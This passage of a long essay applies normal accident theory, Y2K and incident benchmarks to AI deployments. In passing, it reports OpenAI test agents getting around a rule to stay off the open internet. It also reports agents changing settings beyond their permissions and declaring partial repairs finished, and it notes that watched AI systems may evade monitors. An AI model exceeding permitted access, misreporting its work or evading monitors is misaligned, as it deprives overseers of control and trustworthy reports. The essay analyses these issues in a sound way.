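1 − (1 − 0.001)^(100 × 10) = 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

The chance of an accident somewhere is therefore about 63 percent. But any particular system has only a 1 percent chance of an accident in those ten years, and about a 4 percent chance in forty. It would have to run for about 3,000 years before its chance reached 95 percent.

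The risk also has to stay roughly constant. If each system's yearly chance of an accident halved every year because its owners learned from experience, the chance that at least one of the 100 systems ever had an accident would be about 18 percent, however long they ran. Perrow can't assume that risks never fall, because he gives air traffic control as an example of a system that improved.

The same arithmetic applies to house fires and to dams that fail at a single weak spot, so calling accidents inevitable in this sense doesn't require a theory of complexity and coupling. The theory also has to explain why the yearly chance of an accident stays above zero in some systems despite their owners' efforts.

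It can also explain why people underestimate that chance. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Fukushima* (2011) argues that severe reactor accidents have been much more frequent than risk models predicted, partly because the models deal poorly with events that disable several safety systems at once. A model that treats two backups as independent will put the chance of losing both near zero, but a tsunami can flood them together.

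### Few cases and vague terms

Hopkins (1999), in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its terms are too poorly defined to show which ones, and that it has very little relevance to policy. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, argues that even Perrow's founding case was not a normal accident, and attributes it to management failures, particularly in passing on information.

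Perrow's treatment of Fukushima supports the complaint about vagueness. In 2011 he cited it as the kind of unpredictable, cascading disaster that normal accidents produce. In 2012, after the plant's owner had admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, he said it was not a normal accident. If an ignored warning is enough to disqualify an accident, thorough investigations will keep removing accidents from the category.

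Perrow can fairly reply that even a small category of normal accidents matters if it includes catastrophes that good management cannot prevent. Management failure is also an easy explanation to stretch, as it was with Boeing. But if Hopkins is right about Three Mile Island, Perrow needs another clear example, and he has himself excluded most of the famous disasters.

Vague terms also make the theory hard to refute. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, argue that a clean record never rules out a future accident, and that an analyst can often draw the boundary of a system so that a normal accident did or did not happen. For example, when data centers dropped off the Virginia grid in 2024, an analyst who looked at one building would find no accident, while one who looked at the whole grid might well find one.

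Silvast and Kelman still want engineers to learn the theory, because society behaves as if it were false. A better reply is to make the theory testable by attaching numbers to it. If someone claimed that each system had a 0.001 chance of an accident per year, 3,000 years of combined operation without one would be strong evidence against the claim, since that would have only a 5 percent chance of happening. Analysts can also define a system's boundary before anything goes wrong. Wolf's refinery study, despite its flaws, could have produced some evidence against the theory.

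### Aircraft carriers and nuclear near misses

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other high reliability researchers looked for organizations that run hazardous technologies safely and found them in air traffic control and on American aircraft carriers. These organizations put safety first, study small mistakes and let authority shift to whoever knows most. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. This directly challenges Perrow's claim that no organization can combine central control with local freedom.

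Perrow replied that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organization follows these practices, according to *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a rejoinder to him. His claim is consistent with a good safety record, since an unlikely accident can still happen, but it doesn't explain the record.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, offer a better explanation of why air traffic control and aircraft carriers are safe, and it counts against both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. Air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, for example by dividing the airspace into separate sectors. A sailor can safely abort a landing on a carrier because a carrier in peacetime usually has little traffic around it, whereas a pilot who aborts a landing at a busy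 airport may come too close to a plane taking off from a crossing runway. These organizations therefore do not show that good management can make tightly coupled systems safe.

The practices may not transfer well to AI either. La Porte and a colleague wrote that people in high reliability organizations know "almost everything technical about what they are doing", and that their technical processes are relatively stable. Neither is true of AI companies. Dietterich also accepts that the practices have limits. He reports that when police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events, 2,451 of the system's 2,685 alarms were false. He thinks a careful organization could handle the errors by having people check every alarm, but an officer wearing a body camera could not do this during a confrontation, so he would not deploy the technology there.

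Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear forces, which had an apparently excellent safety record. According to his publisher, Princeton University Press, his research in formerly classified archives revealed a "hidden history" of close calls. Sagan's *Limits of safety* gives three reasons why these forces are less safe than they look: extra safety devices can create hidden common-mode failures, one system's failure quickly brings down others, and people protecting narrow interests learn too little from their mistakes.

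In 1979, data from a training tape entered the missile warning computers at the same time as a brief circuit failure at a ground station, and the United States began preparing to retaliate for a Soviet attack that wasn't happening. Leveson and colleagues point out that near misses like this can support either theory. The false alert can be read as evidence of how close the country came to disaster or as evidence that the defenses held.

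If thirty near misses had each had a 10 percent chance of becoming a disaster, the chance of escaping all thirty would have been about 4 percent. A clean record therefore suggests that the chance per near miss was lower than 10 percent, but it cannot show that the chance was zero. It also matters what stopped each one, because a safeguard that worked as planned will probably work again, while luck may not recur. Sagan's evidence refutes the idea that a long safe record proves a system safe, but it does not show that an accidental nuclear war was ever likely.

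### Reliability, safety and design

Leveson and colleagues also argue that both theories confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable losses. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had reliable parts and was still unsafe. Its legs produced brief false signals when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers had expected. Following its specification, the software treated the signals as a landing and shut off the engines, and the lander fell to the surface and was lost.

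This objection counts against Perrow's definitions, which require something to fail, but it makes his pessimism more plausible. If an accident can happen while every part works, a system can go wrong in more ways than he considered.

One objection to Perrow's pessimism is that he rates whole industries, even though engineers choose how complex and tightly coupled each system will be. He also concentrates on backups, which add complexity, whereas Leveson and colleagues prefer measures that often reduce it, such as replacing a dangerous material or shaping plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires. They would write safety constraints for the whole system, such as a rule that the power must never be on while the access door is open. An engineer can enforce that rule without foreseeing every combination of failures that could leave someone touching a live wire, which is a good answer to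 the claim that designers would have to rehearse them all.

Part of their evidence is weaker. They argue that accident rates do not match Perrow's chart, because airliners are very safe while refineries, chemical plants and mines are not. But Perrow placed chemical plants beside nuclear plants, not with ordinary manufacturing, and he was predicting only system accidents, which are a small share of all accidents. The safety of airliners is harder for him to explain. He also admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred some ratings from how often systems had accidents, which would make the chart circular.

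Constraints also have limits, because somebody has to think of the dangerous state and whatever enforces the constraint can fail. OpenAI clearly required its test agents to stay off the open internet, and the agents found ways around the restriction. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that simple, loosely coupled designs are often inefficient and may not do the job, and that the surest way to satisfy a safety constraint is not to build the system. Perrow could accept both points. Their disagreement with him is mostly about how much safer engineers can make a system before they have to sacrifice its purpose.

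### Four military cases

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that both theories' explanations start too late, because many military accidents begin years earlier, when officials and contractors decide how to develop software. The American military has usually used a "waterfall" process, in which contractors write the requirements, then design, build and test the software in that order. Operators see the software near the end, when changing its basic design is too expensive.

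Ding chose three accidents that others had blamed on complex software or poor training, and one operation in which the software did well. For each case, he compared the three theories' predictions with declassified documents, archived discussions, and interviews with contractors and officials. The strongest evidence for his theory would be a known flaw that came from the development process, added no complexity, and could not be fixed by training.

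A Patriot air defense battery had such a flaw in 1991. Its software lost track of time when it ran for long periods, and the battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Specialists had already written a fix but did not hurry to install it because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it.

The four main cases are less clear-cut.

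| Case | Evidence for a normal accident | Evidence for earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | The computer may have moved the airliner's tracking number to an American plane that was landing | The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending |
| Patriot, 2003 | Radars following the same aircraft created false missile tracks, in one of three incidents | Exercises had already shown that the system misidentified friendly aircraft |
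| USS *John S. McCain*, 2017 | Crew at several stations could take over steering, in a crowded sea lane | Designers replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting the Navy's own experts |
| Kabul airlift, 2021 | The planning software struggled with far more flights than its designers had expected | Developers worked closely with users and fixed it within 12 hours |

The *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending toward them. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had pushed for a display of how fast a plane's altitude was changing. Without that display, the crew had to compare readings in their heads or on paper. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the requirements in one meeting that lasted a few hours. The evidence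 about the tracking number still does not rule out Perrow's explanation.

In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, another locked its radar onto an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery. A third battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. These were three of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide, so the system was tightly coupled. But the identification problem did not surprise pilots, who were afraid to fly near Patriots.

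The *McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its captain had switched the navigation system to a backup mode that removed some safeguards. He had got used to running it that way partly because he did not understand some of the system's automated functions. This workaround made the accident more likely, although high reliability researchers praise experienced people who work around the rules.

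The Kabul airlift is Ding's example of success. The Air Force's own software unit, Kessel Run, built the program that scheduled flights for the evacuation of more than 120,000 people from Afghanistan. When the program began to fail, engineers tested repairs on a copy while liaison officers told them what users needed. Testing on a copy is also a form of decoupling, so Perrow's theory could explain part of the success. Ding notes that the operation lasted only 17 days, and that a failure would have had milder consequences, such as a plane landing somewhere that would not accept its passengers.

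Ding makes a strong case that officials could have prevented some of these accidents. He does not show that the waterfall process usually leads to accidents, because he studied three accidents and none of the many systems built through the same process that had no accident. His theory also complements Perrow's more than it replaces it, since Ding himself says that procurement can be the reason a military ends up with a complex, tightly coupled system.

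For military AI, he recommends involving operators from the start and releasing improvements in small steps, though he doubts that frequent releases suit nuclear command and control. He also warns that the Pentagon has talked about this approach more than it has adopted it. Neural networks add a difficulty that older software mostly lacked, because fine-tuning away a fault that operators complain about could introduce one they have never seen. Frequent updates would be safer if the military retested the whole system each time and kept the previous version ready.

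### How strong a conclusion AI can support

The claim that every system will have an accident is too strong. It holds only over unlimited time and only if the risk does not keep falling, and owners will replace most AI deployments within a few years. The claim that no design can remove the possibility of an accident is probably true of systems that have to be both complex and fast, but that possibility could be very small. Few people would give up a useful technology because of a one-in-a-billion risk, even if nobody could remove it.

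The claim about many systems can support a conclusion about AI because there may be so many deployments. Suppose there were 100,000 complex, tightly coupled AI deployments, each a hundred times safer than the systems in the first example, with a 0.00001 chance of a system accident each year. Over ten years they would have ten such accidents on average, and the chance of having none would be less than one in 20,000. The claim that no design can remove the risk still helps explain why the yearly chance is unlikely to fall to almost zero.

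This makes system accidents with AI close to certain, but not catastrophes. If one in a thousand of those accidents were catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe in the ten years would be about 1 percent. If one in ten were, it would be about 63 percent. Nobody has measured the yearly chance of an accident or the share of accidents that would be catastrophic, and that share depends largely on what people let these systems control. The argument about AI should therefore conclude only that, among many deployments that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, some will very probably have system accidents, though any particular deployment may never have one.

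## The year 2000 problem as a test of the theory

The year 2000 problem, usually called Y2K, was a rare chance to test Perrow's ideas because the trouble was expected to start on a known date. Perrow published a forecast about two months beforehand and thought the outcome would show how robust modern societies were.

### The fault

Programmers in the 1960s stored years as two digits because storage was expensive, and they assumed their programs would be replaced long before 2000. The New York Review of Books gave the example of a bank's computer calculating the age of a loan issued in 1995. In 1999 it would calculate 99 − 95 and get 4 years, but in 2000 it would calculate 00 − 95 and get −95. Depending on the program, the computer might then stop or produce a string of wrong results.

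Hardware had the same fault. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes personal computers whose clock chip updated only the last two digits of the year. Many reset to April 1, 1980 when given a date their operating system treated as impossible. Factories used equipment with similar computers and with small industrial controllers that also used two-digit years. In February 1999 a US Senate committee wrote in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that probably only a small percentage of such embedded chips were faulty, but that millions might need replacing and most were hard to reach.

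Many of these systems also relied on one another. A program with the wrong date could send wrong figures to other programs, and power companies and telephone companies needed each other to work efficiently.

### Perrow's forecast

In a postscript to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow wrote that Y2K "could be the quintessential Normal Accident". He argued that nobody could fully anticipate the small date-reading failures or imagine how they would interact, and that tight coupling could turn them into a cascade. He was also suspicious of the electricity industry's claim to be ready, because "ready" seemed to mean able to cope with failures rather than free of them.

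Perrow gave no probability, but according to a March 2000 review, also titled *Normal Accidents*, he did say in advance what each outcome would mean. Breakdowns and social chaos would support his view that critical systems were too computerized and too tightly linked. If January 1 passed quietly, either the systems were less interdependent than people had thought or, more likely, the preparations had worked. Perrow deserves some credit for naming a result that would count against his view, but he had also said in advance that he would favor the preparations as the explanation for it.

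The economist Edward Yardeni, in his *Y2K Book* (1998), thought a worldwide recession was possible, lasting at least a year and perhaps as severe as the one in 1973–74. By November 1999, when Perrow's new edition appeared, forecasts were milder. The US Department of Commerce's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999) compared the problem to a marathon runner's tangled shoelace.

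### What happened

Organizations around the world reported hundreds of computer problems after January 1, 2000, but they corrected most of them quickly, and none caused serious disruption, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem.

| What failed | What followed |
|---|---|
| A bank's electronic transfers for Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people | $50 million in payments arrived a day late |
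| Seven of the Navajo Nation police's eight dispatch servers | Staff worked by hand until January 19 |
| Card software at shops that had not installed a free upgrade | Some customers' cards were charged twice |
| The ground station of a military intelligence satellite system | The system's performance fell |
| Milwaukee's phone directory, after a Y2K update introduced new bugs | The phone company agreed to reprint the government listings |

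The committee could not verify every incident, and the true number was certainly higher. Thirty-two countries told the official international center they had no incidents, though news services had reported many there. Still, a government could hardly have hidden a failure as large as a national blackout.

The United States spent about $100 billion preparing for the year 2000 problem, including roughly $8.5 billion by the federal government. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* gives estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion for worldwide spending. Even the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which had fewer than 2,500 employees, needed $17 million.

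Countries that spent far less came through about as well. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under United Nations auspices, adjusted each country's spending for its number of automated systems, and the resulting index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. In January 1999 The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* reported a forecast that half of Japan's companies would suffer a "mission-critical failure", compared with 15 percent of American ones. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* quotes Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in an international Y2K group, as saying, "We expected there to be some significant blowouts."

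### The repairs worked

Date errors had already stopped equipment. Thomas recounts that on December 31, 1996, the last day of a leap year, the control system of an aluminum plant subtracted the day's number, 366, from 366, got zero, and shut the plant down, damaging equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time and overrode the system by hand. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its factories forward to the last day of 1999, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. The shops that charged customers twice are also good evidence, because the upgrade they had neglected would have prevented the double charges.

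Repairs can also explain part of the difference in spending. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reported that the cost of fixing a line of code fell from one or two dollars in 1996 to a few cents as automatic tools improved. Late starters could also skip work that others had shown to be unnecessary. John Koskinen, who led the American government's effort, gave the example of elevators in a statement reposted by the Co-Intelligence Institute. Engineers had feared they would malfunction, but about a year of testing found no problem.

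In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin rejects this explanation. He argues that late starters could not have borrowed much from early starters if safety depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices, and that if they could, Australia should have waited as Italy did. In the first argument, he underrates how much work late starters could save by knowing which kinds of device never fail. The second argument is better, although not every country could have waited for another to go first.

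Most of those who say the repairs worked had a stake in them. Thomas ran the international Y2K services of the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche, and the Senate committee had spent two years urging people to prepare. Slate quotes Leon Kappelman, a professor who served on several Y2K committees, as estimating that 80 to 90 percent of the money was well spent, but questions whether anyone could know if he was right.

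### The systems had more slack than people feared

Most of the failures did not spread. A hospital can wait a day for a payment, and a police force can dispatch officers without a computer. The International Y2K Cooperation Center concluded that infrastructure is connected and resilient, because its operators are used to keeping services running through technical faults.

The errors were also spread over time. Quiggin points out that many organizations began their 2000 fiscal year during 1999, and that financial programs deal with future dates as well as past ones. Surveys before the rollover found that more than 70 percent of companies had already had a Y2K problem, though the public noticed almost none of these problems. January 1, 2000 was a Saturday, which gave most offices and markets two days to find faults before they opened.

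Some of this slack was temporary, because many organizations had extra staff on duty that night and some infrastructure operators had switched to manual control. The preparations removed faults and also loosened the coupling, so January 2000 does not show how the same systems would have coped with a surprise.

Perrow had reason to expect less trouble, because the offices that send out bills and wages probably belong with the post office among the linear, loosely coupled systems on his own chart. In the postscript he treated dependence between organizations as tight coupling, but one organization can depend completely on another and still be loosely coupled to it if it can wait a few days for what it needs.

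### The danger was overstated

Quiggin's best evidence comes from small businesses and schools, many of which did little to prepare and had few problems when they reopened in January. He concludes that most organizations should have fixed systems only when they failed, except for a few critical systems that had to run continuously.

Forecasters were furthest off about embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999 they expected 2 to 3 percent to fail, but tests in the last months of 1999 put the rate at 0.001 percent. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that only 83 used dates and about three of those had a problem. A "failure" often meant only that a device recorded the wrong date while continuing to work. The International Y2K Cooperation Center complained that people too rarely asked "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready.

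Quiggin also argues that the evidence was decisive by mid-1999. The Gartner Group, a consultancy, had estimated that 35 percent of failures would happen during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a failure in a critical system in 1999, Quiggin put the best estimate for 2000 at zero. This is too confident, because if the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been two, there would still have been about a 14 percent chance of seeing none, and about four would have been expected in 2000.

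His account of why people overspent is more convincing. A manager who recommended waiting would gain little from being right and be blamed for any failure, while one who repaired everything could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. Thomas, who thinks the danger was real, adds that some suppliers refused to certify equipment that had never contained a clock, so that customers would have to replace it. The National Academies found that the US Air Force became much less tolerant of risk during its Y2K work.

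One early warner, who had written about the problem since 1997, came to agree in *Y2k “Seven Months After”* that the forecasts had been too dark. He attributed his mistaken expectations to alarmist assessments of regional failures and their worldwide effects, but still considered the problem a new kind of global challenge.

All three explanations are probably partly right. The repairs mattered most for old financial software, where programs depended heavily on dates. Forecasters exaggerated the danger most for embedded chips. Slack explains why the faults that remained did so little harm. It is still unknown how much of the money was wasted, and Slate noted in 2009 that no government had gone back to find out.

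### Whether it was a fair test

Perrow's theory concerns interactions that nobody foresees, whereas Y2K was a common-mode failure with a known cause and a known date. Programmers had years to remove the fault, and an operator who saw "1900" on a screen in January 2000 would have quickly worked out why.

Perrow could reply that he called only the interactions unforeseeable, and that the date fault was just the trigger. That is reasonable, but the warning let people remove most of the triggers. The lack of major failures in January 2000 is therefore little evidence about whether a nuclear plant can have a normal accident. A disaster would also have supported the theory less than Perrow supposed, because a shared fault can do enormous damage without any unforeseen interaction, as the CrowdStrike update showed.

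An accident during the preparations fits Perrow's theory better. During Y2K tests at a Los Angeles sewage plant, a computer closed a gate and blocked a major sewer without alerting the staff at their consoles. Orlando Weekly reported that four million gallons of raw sewage spilled onto a street and into a park. Like the safety devices he describes, the test created a new way for the plant to fail.

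Y2K is a much fairer test of forecasts that failures will cascade through computer systems. Hundreds of faults survived the repairs, in economies full of connected computers, and none set off a cascade. The forecasters had paid close attention to which organizations depended on which others, but much less to how long each could manage alone. The International Y2K Cooperation Center found that national coordinators, who were close to the systems, almost always made more accurate predictions than outsiders, though the center was judging people it worked with.

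AI resembles Y2K in that many organizations share the same few models, so one flaw can affect all of them. Forecasters could also repeat the mistake of counting connections without measuring slack. But an AI flaw may have no known cause or date. Programmers could search their code for two-digit years and set a clock forward to see what broke, while nobody can search a model's weights for every way it might fail. AI agents can also act on a mistake for hours, whereas a program with the wrong date usually stopped or printed a bad bill. The police could go back to dispatching by hand in 2000 because their staff still knew how, but the staff of an organization that has left the work to AI for years may not.

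## Whether AI operators could understand what human operators cannot

The argument that AI is a normal accident technology assumes that operators cannot work out what is going wrong in time to stop it. Perrow was writing about human operators, but companies now give some of this work to AI agents. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that resolve faults in a very large production network. Agents that think faster than people would undermine the argument if human operators fail because they think too slowly, but not if they fail because their instruments do not show what they need to know, since the agents would rely on the same instruments.

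### Minds and instruments

Perrow's definition of complex interactions includes sequences that operators cannot see and sequences that they cannot immediately understand. Three Mile Island involved both. The crew could not see the water level in the core, but much of the information they needed was available in the control room, since the newcomer who diagnosed the problem two hours into the accident was reading the same panel.

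Software that checked every reading as it arrived would not have fallen an hour and a half behind, as the printout at Three Mile Island did. It might also have recognized the combination of low pressure and a filling pressurizer from the Davis-Besse accident eighteen months earlier, though a human crew that had read about that accident might have recognized it too.

Thinking faster does not help an operator distinguish faults that produce exactly the same readings. If one of two such faults is three times as common as the other, no operator, human or AI, can be right more than 75 percent of the time from the readings alone. The operator has to change something and watch what happens. At Three Mile Island, closing the backup valve on the same pipe as the relief valve would have tested whether the relief valve was stuck open, and it would also have stopped the leak. Many other tests are slower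 or more dangerous.

### The case for an AI operator

An AI operator does not get tired, which matters when an accident starts at night. It can read far more than a person can, and several copies can each investigate a different explanation, so the whole crew is less likely to settle on the same wrong one.

An AI operator could also rehearse more failures than a human could. If 100 copies each practiced one pair of faulty valves a second in a simulator, they would cover every pair in a plant with a thousand valves in about 83 minutes. Every combination of three would take them 19 days, and every combination of four would take 13 years. The accident at Three Mile Island started with four failures. The simulator would also contain only the interactions that its makers knew about.

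Perrow's centralization dilemma is the conflict between local freedom and central control. A single AI system that received every sensor reading could have both local knowledge and authority over the whole plant. This would remove one of Perrow's reasons for thinking that accidents are inevitable, whereas most safety measures only make them rarer.

An AI operator may miss local knowledge that no sensor reports, such as an odd smell or a colleague's remark that a pump was noisy yesterday. A single controller also makes the plant more centralized, so the controller's mistakes can affect the whole plant. Maas describes a tension between automating functions to make them fast and decentralizing them so that people can respond flexibly to errors.

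### Finding the cause of a failure

The best evidence comes from software operations, because online services fail often and researchers can break copies of them without hurting anyone. These services consist of many small programs that call one another, so a fault in one often shows up as slowness in another.

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) contains 335 failures from three business systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry (measurements, event logs and request records). A model gets half an hour of telemetry and must identify which component failed, when, or why. An answer counts as correct only if every part is right. In January 2025 the best entry, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.3 percent of the cases.

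Scores have since roughly quadrupled, but largely because engineers gave the models more help. Half an hour of this telemetry is about two gigabytes, far more than a model can process at once. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary code to search it and condense the anomalies into short evidence cards, so the model only had to evaluate them. Two models solved 40.6 and 43.9 percent of cases with this method, and at most 15.2 percent with earlier methods.

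Knowledge of past faults helps just as much. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, report that another system, RCAFlow, solved between 34 and 47 percent of cases with a knowledge base of fault-handling rules, and between 10 and 16 percent without it. They also derived rules from audits of an agent's work on one installation of a shopping system. On a second installation with the same layout and the same kinds of fault, these rules raised the share of cases solved from 14.1 to 35.9 percent. These results are encouraging for operators of familiar systems, but operators in a system accident lack this knowledge of how the system fails.

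Two other benchmarks show similar progress. When *ITBench* (2025) appeared, agents resolved 11.4 percent of its incidents in online services. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) introduced a new version, on which every leading model then scored below 50 percent. By late November the best score on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* was 56.2 percent, by GPT-5.6 Sol. The 2025 and 2026 scores are not directly comparable, because in the new version agents only have to identify the causes of an incident from a recorded snapshot.

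AIOpsLab runs its incidents on live systems and tests the stages of an operator's work separately. On Microsoft's *Leaderboard*, the best agent noticed trouble every time, located the faulty part 60 percent of the time and repaired the fault 67 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer and more general model, solved 49 of the 86 incidents (57 percent), according to *AOI* (2026), but 32 of the 86 only required detecting whether something was wrong.

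*EviRCA* traces most of its remaining errors to misjudging evidence the model already had. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AIOpsLab, where agents with the same data differ widely in how well they diagnose faults. This evidence suggests that agents are limited mainly by comprehension, which better models could improve.

But these tests are biased toward failures that someone can explain. Researchers have to know the cause of a failure to mark an answer. OpenRCA allows only eight, five and fifteen possible reasons for a failure in its three systems, and the cause of a system accident may be one that nobody has listed. *SREGym* (2026) points out that an agent working from recorded data also cannot test its ideas on the running system.

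Agents also get some answers right without establishing that they are right. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that OpenRCA's successor found a large share of correct answers to be ungrounded, and *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) found agents that named the right cause without making the checks that would confirm it. A correct guess from a list of eight earns full marks on a test, but an engineer in a control room who has to decide whether to act on that guess cannot tell it from a wrong one.

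### Several faults at once

An operator also has to fix the problem without causing another. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in working copies of real applications, such as an online shop, and gave AI agents an hour to repair each one while simulated customers kept using it. A repair counted only if the service recovered, the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent changed nothing outside its permissions. The study ran 3,000 trials across 20 tasks. The best setup passed 64.3 percent of its trials. Averaged over settings for how long the model reasons, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 59 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 percent.

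The agents were fast, making their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes. But they failed 41 percent of the 1,638 trials in which they made every change in the reference solution. About half of these failures came from stopping before the service had recovered. Most of the rest came from breaking a safety rule, often by undoing their own success.

Twelve of the tasks involved more than one fault, which makes them more like the accidents Perrow studied. Fu and colleagues' counts imply that agents passed about 30 percent of attempts at these tasks and about 43 percent of attempts at the others, though the tasks differ in other ways too. Of the 595 times agents made only part of the necessary repair, they declared the job finished 549 times. They found one fault, saw things improve and stopped looking. The crew at Three Mile Island also settled for explanations that fit part of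 what they saw.

More thinking helped only a little. Among the eight models that offered the same five thinking settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2 percent at the lowest setting to 43.8 percent at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled. The gain was larger on tasks with several faults, at 9.7 points, but the overall gain is uncertain and could be zero.

No people attempted these tasks. Fu and colleagues cite a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9 percent. So far AI operators do not understand more than experts do, at least on problems that experts understand. This could change quickly, given how much the scores have risen since 2025, but a rising score on known faults would still be weak evidence about performance on unknown ones.

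### The monitor as part of the system

An AI operator is one more part that can fail, and people understand it less well than most other parts. Maas warns that automatic monitors can also fail without anyone noticing, which makes a problem harder to isolate.

Incident-Arena shows how an operator can add faults. In about 15 percent of all trials, the agent failed because it changed a setting that the task did not allow it to touch. Fu and colleagues had detailed records for 439 of these cases, and in 261 of them the setting belonged to a different subsystem from the one with the fault. In a plant, such a change would have left staff with a second problem, in a part that had been working.

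The value of an AI operator depends partly on how often it acts when it should not. Suppose a plant has 1,000 alarms a year, most of them harmless, and its staff mishandle ten that lead to accidents. An AI operator might prevent nine of those accidents. But if it responded to every alarm, and one response in a hundred started a new accident, it would cause ten more, and the plant would have eleven accidents a year instead of ten. Fu and colleagues compare 13 benchmarks, including their own, and only one fully tests whether agents leave a healthy system alone.

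An AI operator may share the faults of the AI systems it watches, since even different models make many of the same mistakes. Those systems may also find ways to evade it.

Missing information is harder to fix than a weak model. In the OpenRCA systems, a fault in a computer sometimes leaves no trace in that computer's measurements and shows up only as slowness in the programs it hosts. EviRCA can often infer the source when several programs on one machine slow down together. This works because its designers knew which programs ran on which machine. On the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, the oil reached the engine room through a seal around a shaft, so a monitor would have needed a sensor there or a reason to suspect that route.

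### People as the backup

Companies often answer these objections by keeping a person in charge of the AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this is a weak safeguard. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must still watch for trouble, which people do badly when almost nothing happens, and take over in an emergency, with skills that have faded from lack of use. Taking over requires more skill than usual, because something unusual has gone wrong. If the computer decides faster than a person and uses more information, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

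A better AI operator makes this problem worse. Suppose an engineer handles 50 incidents a year. If an AI operator resolves 64 percent of them, she still gets 18. If it resolves 98 percent, she gets only one, which the AI could not resolve. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practice on a simulator, but she recognized that nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

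Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, wrote in Military Times that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure". His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often stopped with an unexplained error message, and operators learned to press a key to continue, sometimes dozens of times a day. Software flaws caused six overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case, the operator restarted the machine several times and delivered another dose each time.

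The Therac-25 operators could not tell a serious error from a trivial one, so the case does not show that human approval always fails. A person with time, useful information and permission to say no can catch mistakes. But an AI operator's greatest advantage is its speed, and waiting for such a person loses much of that advantage. People who approve actions without time to check them mainly provide someone to blame. Maas calls this a "moral crumple zone", a phrase borrowed from the researcher M. C. Elish.

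### Maas's question and the replies

Maas ended his 2018 paper by asking whether new generations of AI might make more reliable monitors and fail-safes than earlier technology, perhaps by learning to spot "signatures of failure" in other AI systems. He also imagined an arrangement in which the system and its operator could each fail, but never at the same time. He was not hopeful, and concluded that the history of normal accidents suggests "the error always gets through".

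His own point about unrecognized near misses is part of the difficulty, because a monitor cannot learn a pattern from examples that nobody has identified. It could still watch for anything unusual, but it would raise many false alarms.

Dietterich, writing in the same year, is more optimistic. He wants AI to monitor its own behavior, its environment and the people it works with, and to use several different models so that one model's error does not decide the outcome. He also wants it to be able to halt operations when it detects complacency or overconfidence in the human team. This last proposal extends a rule of high reliability organizations, in which anyone can raise an alarm and stop work. Halting suits a factory or a software release, where work can wait, but a hospital ward or a reactor must reach a safe state first. Staff who have seen many needless halts will also look for a way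 to disable them.

Roel Dobbe, who applies systems safety to AI, advises designers to assume that their AI will fail and to show that they know how to prevent harm when it does, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Followed strictly, this advice allows an AI to serve as a fail-safe only where something simpler backs it up, such as a spending limit or a physical valve.

### When an AI operator lowers the risk

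Maas's question has no single answer, because the same AI operator can make one plant safer and another more dangerous, depending on the other choices each plant's owner makes.

| Choice | Lowers the risk | Moves the risk elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Sensors measure what matters, or a safe test can reveal it | The operator acts on a confident guess from indirect readings |
| Independence | It has its own model, power and data feed | It shares these with the system it watches |
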